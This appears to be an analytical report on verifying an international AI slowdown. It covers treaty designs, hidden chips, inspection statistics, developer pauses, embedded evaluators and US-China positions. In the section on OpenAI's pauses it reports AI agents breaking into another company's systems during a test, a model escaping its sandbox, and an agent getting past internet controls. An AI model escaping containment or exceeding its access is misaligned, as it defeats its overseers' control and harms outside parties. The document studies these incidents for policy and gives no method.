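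Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, but don't say when that will be. An Astral Codex Ten essay puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away, though its author has also recommended grants to organisations that are building it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says in a summary of its verification work that some things can be verified today and that investment could greatly expand the list "in the next few years".

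The estimated costs of verification are small compared with the cost of the data centres. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from 2026, estimates that taps inside a data centre would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the centre's total cost, or $100 million to $750 million for a $50 billion centre. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that the plan would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. None of these figures includes the harm from leaked secrets, which a government may care about more.

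Engineers may have a usable verification system in two years, but a hostile state could still beat it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that nobody has yet established how well some of the hardware methods work in practice. Companies and governments also have to decide what the tools should prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by a developer of such tools, asks them which claims matter most, since some tools can check only one kind of claim.

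An imperfect system may be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about the MIRI design, argues that a party to an agreement wants any cheating to stay secret, so the system doesn't have to prevent every secret job. This is the reasoning behind the earlier deterrence condition.

### Two designs for an agreement

How good the instruments must be depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a halt that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Some models that were already public when the paper was written had training runs above the limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

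The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a slowdown followed by a pause, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Until the pause, companies keep training new models under a capability limit that both governments raise together.

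| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed in audited clusters, under a rising limit |
| Chips outside monitored sites | At most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in one place | As few as possible, with an estimated 1.5 per cent unlocated |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory | Supply under joint control, deliveries only to audited sites |
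| Research | Bans on work towards superintelligence | Open to both sides |
| Duration | Potentially decades | A five-year pause, with superintelligence in 2040 |

The MIRI design would require much more precise monitoring. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half of that in practice. The 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would therefore need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but about 770 could do it in a month. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, 770 would be 0.8 per cent of capacity, which a power meter could easily miss. Such a run would also be well below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to verify, since 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

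Hidden chips make the difference larger. If a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and hides 1.5 per cent, its 15,000 secret chips could exceed the MIRI limit in a day and a half. Plan A can tolerate hidden chips better because the audited clusters keep advancing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that a hidden programme of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

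Letting the audited clusters grow also makes the hidden chips matter less. If the audited stock doubles each year, the 15,000 hidden chips fall from 1.5 to about 0.2 per cent of the total in three years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that adding computing power is good in a coordinated slowdown, provided the parties prepare for the deal to break down. But in Gan's model, growth in computing power shortens the response window. The two claims are compatible if inspectors can reliably stop a country from using its declared chips in secret. If they cannot, a country could also use each new audited data centre for a breakout.

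Inspectors would also look for different kinds of research under each design. Under a ban, they have to prove that nobody is doing the banned research, which is difficult because a few people with a good idea are hard to find. Plan A would have both sides work in the open, so hiding research would itself be a breach. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that openness could show both sides which lines of work are frightening enough to stop. But the leader would give away its methods, which would shorten its response window.

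China's acceptance of Plan A would be weak evidence that it feared losing control of AI. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, so it might sign for that reason alone. Acceptance by the United States would be stronger evidence of such a fear, because the United States would be giving up a lead.

### When better algorithms lower the threshold

A limit on training operations controls capability only as long as a given capability takes the same number of operations to reach. Suppose better algorithms cut that number to a third each year. After four years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1.2 × 10²², and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in 18 days. A year later, training it would take fewer than 10²² operations and so need no approval.

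Scher and colleagues would allow their thresholds to change, which is partly why they want to restrict research. But lowering the thresholds brings more ordinary computing under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to control the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against capabilities that will later become cheap. Astral Codex Ten likewise expects trustless deals to become impossible once a dangerous system can be trained on academic-grade hardware.

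Small hidden projects may benefit less from new algorithms than this calculation implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer used computing power about 6 times as efficiently as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and about 28 times as efficiently in runs of 10¹⁷. If other advances follow this pattern, a team with 16 chips can't get their full value. But these experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than the MIRI proposal's lower threshold, so they are only weak evidence about the runs an agreement would cover.

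Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing power each time it answers. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that this could undermine rules based on training thresholds. If the limit were 10²⁴ training operations, an inspector could confirm that both sides had complied, but their systems could still have improved.

### What an inspection does to belief

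Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating. Inspectors raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if B is cheating and 5 per cent of the time if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, B cheats in 100 and complies in 900.

| | B is cheating | B is complying | Chance that B is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 45 | 80/125 = 64% |
| Clean report | 20 | 855 | 20/875 = 2.3% |

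A clean report lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating to about 2 per cent, and an alarm raises it to 64 per cent. Even after an alarm from a fairly good system, there is more than a one in three chance that B has done nothing wrong, because A initially thought B was probably honest.

A second clean report would reduce the estimate to 0.5 per cent, but only if the second inspection had an independent chance of catching whatever the first had missed. Suppose half of A's original suspicion concerned a hidden data centre that the inspectors never visit. Clean reports from the declared sites would provide no evidence about that data centre, so A's estimate couldn't fall below 5.3 per cent however many it received, and further visits to the same sites would be a waste of effort.

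False alarms also add up. With one inspection a month and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest B has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year. The parties could agree to act only when two independent methods both raise an alarm. If each method has the error rates above, B's yearly chance of a false accusation falls to 3 per cent, and when both methods raise an alarm, there is a 97 per cent chance that B is cheating. The chance of detecting cheating at each inspection falls from 80 to 64 per cent, just above the 63 per cent required in the earlier example.

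### When the parties dispute an alarm

B will usually deny cheating whether or not it cheated, so A learns almost nothing from the denial. The two sides are more likely to dispute the sensor's error rate. If B's engineers say that it raises false alarms 20 per cent of the time, the same alarm implies only a 31 per cent chance that B is cheating. That leaves a 69 per cent chance that B is pausing, just above the 67 per cent that A needed in the base case at the start. A would therefore stay in the pause if it accepted the engineers' figure and leave if it kept its own.

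Other governments may disagree about whether B cheated even if they accept the same error rates. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent before the alarm would raise it to 14 per cent, while one that had put it at 50 per cent would raise it to 94 per cent. If A resumes training in good faith, B's friends could easily think A was using the alarm as a pretext.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses. A could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks, or require B to shut down the cluster temporarily. A second, independent inspection with the same error rates would either lower A's estimate from 64 to 27 per cent or raise it to 97. A would learn much less from it if a fault that caused a false reading in the first inspection also caused one in the second.

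B might refuse the second inspection. If an honest B would refuse 20 per cent of the time to protect its secrets and a cheating B would refuse 70 per cent, a refusal raises the estimated probability that B is cheating from 64 to 86 per cent. Both refusal rates are guesses, and such guesses can be badly wrong, as they were about Iraq in the 1990s. A follow-up that takes three months also leaves three months less to respond.

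The parties could settle part of this argument before they sign. Each could run secret test jobs in its own data centres while the other's inspectors tried to find them. Both would then have a record of how often the instruments missed a job or raised a false alarm, and B would find it harder to dispute an error rate it had helped measure.

### Why compliance reveals little about intentions

B may behave well only because inspectors are there. As with the pause offers described earlier, strong inspection makes B comply whether it has the assurance ranking or the prisoner's dilemma ranking. If A thinks the two rankings equally likely at the start, it should still think so after ten years of clean reports. A would have good reason to expect B to comply next month under the same inspection, but would know no more than before about what B would do if the inspectors left.

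A would learn more from a clean report if inspections deterred cheating less. Suppose a B with the prisoner's dilemma ranking wanted to win so badly that it would cheat 60 per cent of the time, even though inspectors would catch it in 80 per cent of those cases. It would produce a clean report only half the time, compared with 95 per cent for a B with the assurance ranking. A clean report would raise the chance that B had the assurance ranking from 50 to 66 per cent. But to learn this, A would have to run a real risk of a successful breakout, and few governments would choose to do so.

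A breach can also be hard to attribute. A company may train a forbidden model without its government's knowledge or with its government's quiet approval. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations on their own territory. A government that reports a violation before foreign inspectors find it probably wasn't behind it, while failing to report an obvious violation makes a government look complicit.

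Inspectors may also notice preparations, such as idle clusters wired for training or a reserve of chips much larger than B's declared needs. These show what B could do and how soon, but even if B is willing to accept a slowdown, it might keep the same reserve as insurance because it doesn't trust A.

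## Observed conduct of AI developers

No inspectors yet check whether AI companies keep to a limit, so governments and rival firms have to judge the companies by what they say and do. In 2026 the heads of several leading developers said they wanted to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work. How much this reveals about their intentions depends on whether a developer that meant to keep racing would have done the same.

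### What the companies said

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. A rival unwilling to pause could say this as safely as a willing one, because nobody expected every other developer to stop.

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. An executive who signed therefore committed the company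 to nothing. The number of ordinary employees who signed, which soon passed 1,200, is more informative, because a company that races against its researchers' wishes may lose some of them. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote in September that many of his colleagues felt trapped. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports him saying that their firms could either stop and be replaced by less conscientious ones, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

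Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down.

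The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei also argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supported tighter controls on chip exports. He listed four possible levels of cooperation with China: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a limit on the speed at which AI improves itself, and a broad slowdown or pause. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* reported that he thought a broad slowdown or pause was unlikely soon, because it would be hard to verify and someone might cheat.

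*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, compares Amodei's plan with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a cautious leader may pause while the laggard races. It argues that Amodei assumes China won't stop and that he wants export controls to keep it from catching up, whereas the laggard in the model stops racing once it fears a catastrophe enough. Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal, and a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that he wants to slow down from a secure lead.

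In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. If everyone paused, only the first reason would disappear. The other two would make even a joint pause less attractive to him, which is in some tension with his remark at Davos. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His statements so far are better evidence that he would join a slowdown than a full halt.

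*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting before Amodei's first essay appeared. Private remarks can be better evidence than public ones, as Tokyo's cables were in 1921, but an executive who addresses a whole company should expect a leak. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also making the case publicly that week. When Amodei's essay came out, Altman endorsed it and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* quotes a later post in which he explained that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'".

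Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei, reports that he told the companies to police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. His dissent makes the endorsements by Altman and Hassabis slightly more informative, because it shows that the head of a large developer could refuse. But ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg also said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, so developers who disagree about a general slowdown may still act similarly.

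### Pledges that a company can rewrite

A pledge constrains a company only if breaking it has serious consequences. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released a third-level model in May 2025 without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise.

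In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer willing to pause only if others do might well make this change, but so would one unwilling to pause even then, so the change is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a verified slowdown. It shows more clearly that a developer can withdraw a voluntary pledge when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

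Signing the White House accord of 29 September also doesn't show whether a developer supports a slowdown, because supporters and opponents both signed it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised in the accord to use independent auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Meta signed it two weeks after Zuckerberg had spoken against a general slowdown.

### What the pauses cost

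OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the pause lasted two weeks and covered models OpenAI was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI by a few weeks at most.

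OpenAI had strong reasons to stop. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Even a developer that only wanted to win the race would need to find out why its systems were attacking outsiders, and would want to reassure customers and regulators.

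A pause after a serious incident is weaker evidence that a developer would accept a verified slowdown than a pause without one. In an example with invented numbers, an observer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. Without an incident, a willing developer would pause 30 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 5 per cent, so a pause should raise the observer's estimate that the developer is willing from 50 to 86 per cent. After a serious incident, a willing developer would pause 90 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 60 per cent, so a pause should raise the estimate only to 60 per cent. If the developer did not pause after the incident, the estimate should fall to 20 per cent.

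In September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past internet controls during a training run on 20 September. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says that the suspension harmed the company's competitive position and that a developer which slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are keeping comparable standards. The harm may have been smaller than it seems, because OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service, and it could have used some of the idle training chips to serve customers. OpenAI had also said that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company and gave outsiders no date or test to check.

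News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a nearly finished product costs more than delaying one that doesn't exist yet. But a model that takes unauthorised actions could expose OpenAI to lawsuits, so even a developer unwilling to accept a slowdown might have held it back.

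A company that withholds a model from the public has not necessarily slowed frontier development, since it can use the model internally to build the next one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted. Outsiders who looked only at public releases could therefore think a company had slowed down when it had sped up.

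Anthropic also withheld its Mythos Preview model in April because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Amodei says such decisions probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic later suspended two of its models for several weeks, but it did so to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026), so the suspension is not evidence that it is willing to slow down.

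Anthropic's best evidence is its decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called the six-week delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, six weeks is almost half of that lead. At the speed METR estimated, Anthropic also gives up as much progress in six weeks as it once made in twelve, though it loses less if its other research continues.

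From outside, though, a deliberate delay looks the same as a missed schedule. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, which it described as a way to protect the model from theft. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. But the stated reason makes the delay weaker evidence of willingness to slow down, since a developer determined to win would want to prevent theft just as much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his explanation. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not punish the company for it.

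### How developers could check each other

Anthropic and OpenAI would each find it easier to pause if they could see that the other had paused. Embedded evaluators could help, because they can follow a training run from inside the company and report to people outside it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that evaluators can measure the pace of development as well as the safety of finished models.

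OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted outside evaluators, but on considerably different terms. During the summer, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and found weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access to its internal systems, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised.

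| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 July to 11 August | From October | Four months, agreed in November |
| Staff | One from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Access | Escorted, using OpenAI devices on site | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models, training data, records and researchers |
| What the company may remove from reports | Sensitive information, without evaluators disclosing the removals | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
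| What evaluators may say about removals | Nothing specific | What kind of material is missing and whether they agree | How the removals affect their conclusions |

A company that planned to race could accept the first arrangement with little risk. It would find METR's terms at Anthropic harder to accept, because Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. METR later published an estimate that is in some tension with Anthropic's calls for a slower pace. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

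Six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. If a company has 50 substantial projects and each evaluator can follow two, the six can cover 12, which gives them a 24 per cent chance of watching the right one. That is just below the 25 per cent chance of detection needed for deterrence in the mildest of the earlier examples.

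The evaluators' independence is also in question. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor that depends on a developer for much of its income would be an unreliable source on whether that developer had paused.

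METR now has agreements with both companies. In principle it could tell each that the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how the other's models work. But companies already worry that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals, and they would worry more about an evaluator that works for both.

Disclosing computing power would expose fewer secrets. A developer could publish how many chips it uses for training, research and customers, and let its electricity and cloud suppliers confirm the total. This would reveal a large undeclared cluster but not secret training on declared chips.

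OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of capability based on how well they predict the next word in a text. Competitors could learn something from these figures, so OpenAI gives up some advantage by publishing them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

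People who move between companies are another source of information. A researcher who joins a rival knows whether the former employer was still training when it claimed to have stopped, although confidentiality agreements limit what the researcher may say. Employers can also discourage staff from talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

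### Competition law

Each company may slow down by itself, but an agreement to slow down together could be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint limit on new models might count as such a restriction. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. A company can face enforcement action even for a public offer. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war.

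Amodei therefore asked the government for exemptions that would let US developers agree on limits. In early September, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws had asked developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But their request doesn't protect companies from federal antitrust law.

Legal risk makes the absence of an agreement hard to interpret. Developers willing to slow down may not be coordinating because their lawyers advise against it, while unwilling ones can use the law as an excuse. Altman said companies should not wait for legislation or exemptions before strengthening their safeguards. That is sound advice for measures each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but it doesn't solve the problem of agreeing on a joint limit on pace.

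Legislation could slow AI companies down without requiring them to make an agreement with each other. In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its own new frontier models. One would expect this difference from a company that will slow down a little alone and much more if others do, but also from one that wants the law to hold back its rivals.

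### Sincerity or self-interest

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit that applied to everyone would have helped it stay ahead. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected to the November essay on the grounds that strict rules could keep out smaller firms that can't afford as many lawyers. A reputation for caution may also help to attract staff and customers.

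Anthropic's releases support this reading. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more powerful models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its prospectus describes continuous, overlapping releases as essential to staying at the frontier. One of its executives told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing."

Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain as a search for regulatory advantage. Amodei wants licensed outsiders to be able to block his own company's models. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from imposing stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance with new rules to shield companies from lawsuits. A company looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic also delayed its next model when no incident had forced it to, and it let METR publish an inconvenient finding.

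The best evidence of OpenAI's sincerity is that it withheld a model and published its perplexity figures. The stock market explains less of OpenAI's conduct, because Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026. But the company's main pauses followed incidents, and it has not yet given evaluators all the access Altman promised.

The two readings predict much the same conduct from a company that is ahead, since it has room to slow down and benefits if others must. Their predictions differ more once a rival overtakes it. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on a coding index. If Anthropic extended its delay beyond January while Google continued, it would be giving up more than it did in November and would have less to gain from preserving the existing order.

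A firm could also offer to adopt a 60-day wait as soon as named rivals did, with METR confirming that each had complied. A developer that didn't want to wait would hesitate to make that offer because its rivals might accept, but a willing developer might also hesitate because of current competition law.

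## Observed conduct of the United States and China

The third step of Amodei's plan would require governments to negotiate limits with China. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have officially offered the other a verified slowdown, so nobody has seen either one accept or refuse. Each has to guess the other's answer from speeches, regulations and a few modest agreements about AI risk, most of which a government could have produced just as easily whether or not it would accept a slowdown.

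### What American officials say

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, according to the Russian news site The Insider. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters after Xi Jinping's visit later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at at least a year and perhaps two, and said that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to the other side.

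An unwilling government would certainly talk like this, but a willing one would also refuse to slow down alone, which is what many of Trump's critics seemed to be asking of him. A willing government might even hide its interest in a joint pause to get better terms. However, in the remarks that CBS News reported, Trump didn't say he would reconsider if China stopped too, which is some evidence that he was unwilling.

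His claim about the lead makes his refusal more informative. If a country is 12 months ahead and its rival moves no faster than it does, a three-month hold still leaves it nine months ahead. So if Trump believes his own figure, he could accept a short hold without losing the lead but sees little reason to. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In several of the models described earlier, a party that thinks catastrophe very unlikely would rather race alone than pause together. Trump's view of the danger is therefore better evidence that he is unwilling than his remark about brakes, though a bad enough accident could change that view.

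Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, sounds more worried about China. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In the notation used earlier, he was saying that S, the payoff from pausing alone, is very low. Suppose S is −20 rather than 0, with the other payoffs as in the base case. The United States would still prefer a joint pause to racing alone, but it should pause only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that China will. Bessent's fear is therefore compatible with a government that is willing to pause but barely trusts its rival. Such a government should especially want inspectors, because early warning would sharply lower the 92 per cent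 threshold.

Warnings about China also serve a domestic purpose. Trump has directed similar warnings largely at Americans who want to restrict data centres, so both men have reason to exaggerate.

Bessent was more conciliatory in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but needed to manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Even a government that intended to race would want both, because better tests would improve its own models and the channel might prevent an unwanted war. The speech is therefore good evidence that part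 of the administration takes some AI risks seriously, but little evidence of whether Washington would accept a limit.

Many in Washington believe that China would not slow down. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. Johnson's argument assumes that China would continue regardless of what the United States did. He may be right, but China's current AI development doesn't prove it, because a China willing to slow down would also race while the United States was racing.

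### What Chinese officials and commentators say

Also on 14 September, Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American calls for a slowdown. Spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, interprets this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular way of pacing development. A Chinese government willing to accept a verified slowdown would have disliked the essay's call for tighter chip controls as much as an unwilling one, so the reply should hardly change estimates of whether China would accept.

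China's minister of state security was blunter in an article published the same weekend as Amodei's essay. He wrote that some countries were using their lead in AI, and the language of national security, to deny others advanced technology. He called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. The Insider, following a report in The Washington Post, presents the article as a response to the proposed slowdown. But the passage it quotes concerns export controls, and the minister probably finished writing before he could have read the essay. The article shows that he sees AI as a contest for power, but he might still accept a limit that also bound the United States, since the weaker side in a contest may have good reason to want one.

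Commentators in the Chinese press more explicitly called the slowdown a means of containment. A column in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as part of a quiet cold war over AI. Qi, writing in the same paper, quotes several experts who agree. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, says American companies want others to slow down because staying ahead is getting harder. He predicts that "no company will actually slow down." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade calls the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead.

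Ma's claim was too sweeping, since OpenAI had already paused some training in August and Anthropic later delayed its next model. But neither company made its pause conditional on China pausing too, and both remained among the leading developers, so a Chinese official could reasonably remain unimpressed. The suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China also has a better basis than reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount a proposal because a rival made it, since the best-known American proposal combined a slowdown with measures against China.

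Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, told Qi that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. Much Chinese commentary makes the same assumption about Americans. Two governments unwilling to accept a slowdown would correctly suspect each other of being unwilling, but two willing governments might also suspect this and race as a result.

The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. But Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and China would gain if the United States slowed down, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept a slowdown itself.

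### American chip controls

The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced a review of each case instead. On 31 May BIS clarified that companies headquartered in China also need licences for advanced chips delivered to their offices and subsidiaries abroad (Tolomia, 2026).

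In mid-November the US government went further and restricted remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in a third country. BIS (2026) dates its announcement 15 November, though most reports give the 16th. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 Nvidia H100s. Data centres above the limit that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and meets reporting requirements.

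The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) projected that the remote-access rule would take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

A United States unwilling to accept a slowdown would want such a rule, but a willing one might want it too, to keep its lead while it negotiated or to find out where China's computing power is. Exporters now have to keep records of who uses foreign data centres and who owns those customers, and inspectors could later use the same records to check a pause. The rule's threshold is close to the number of H100s, about 770, that could reach the MIRI proposal's training limit within a month. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

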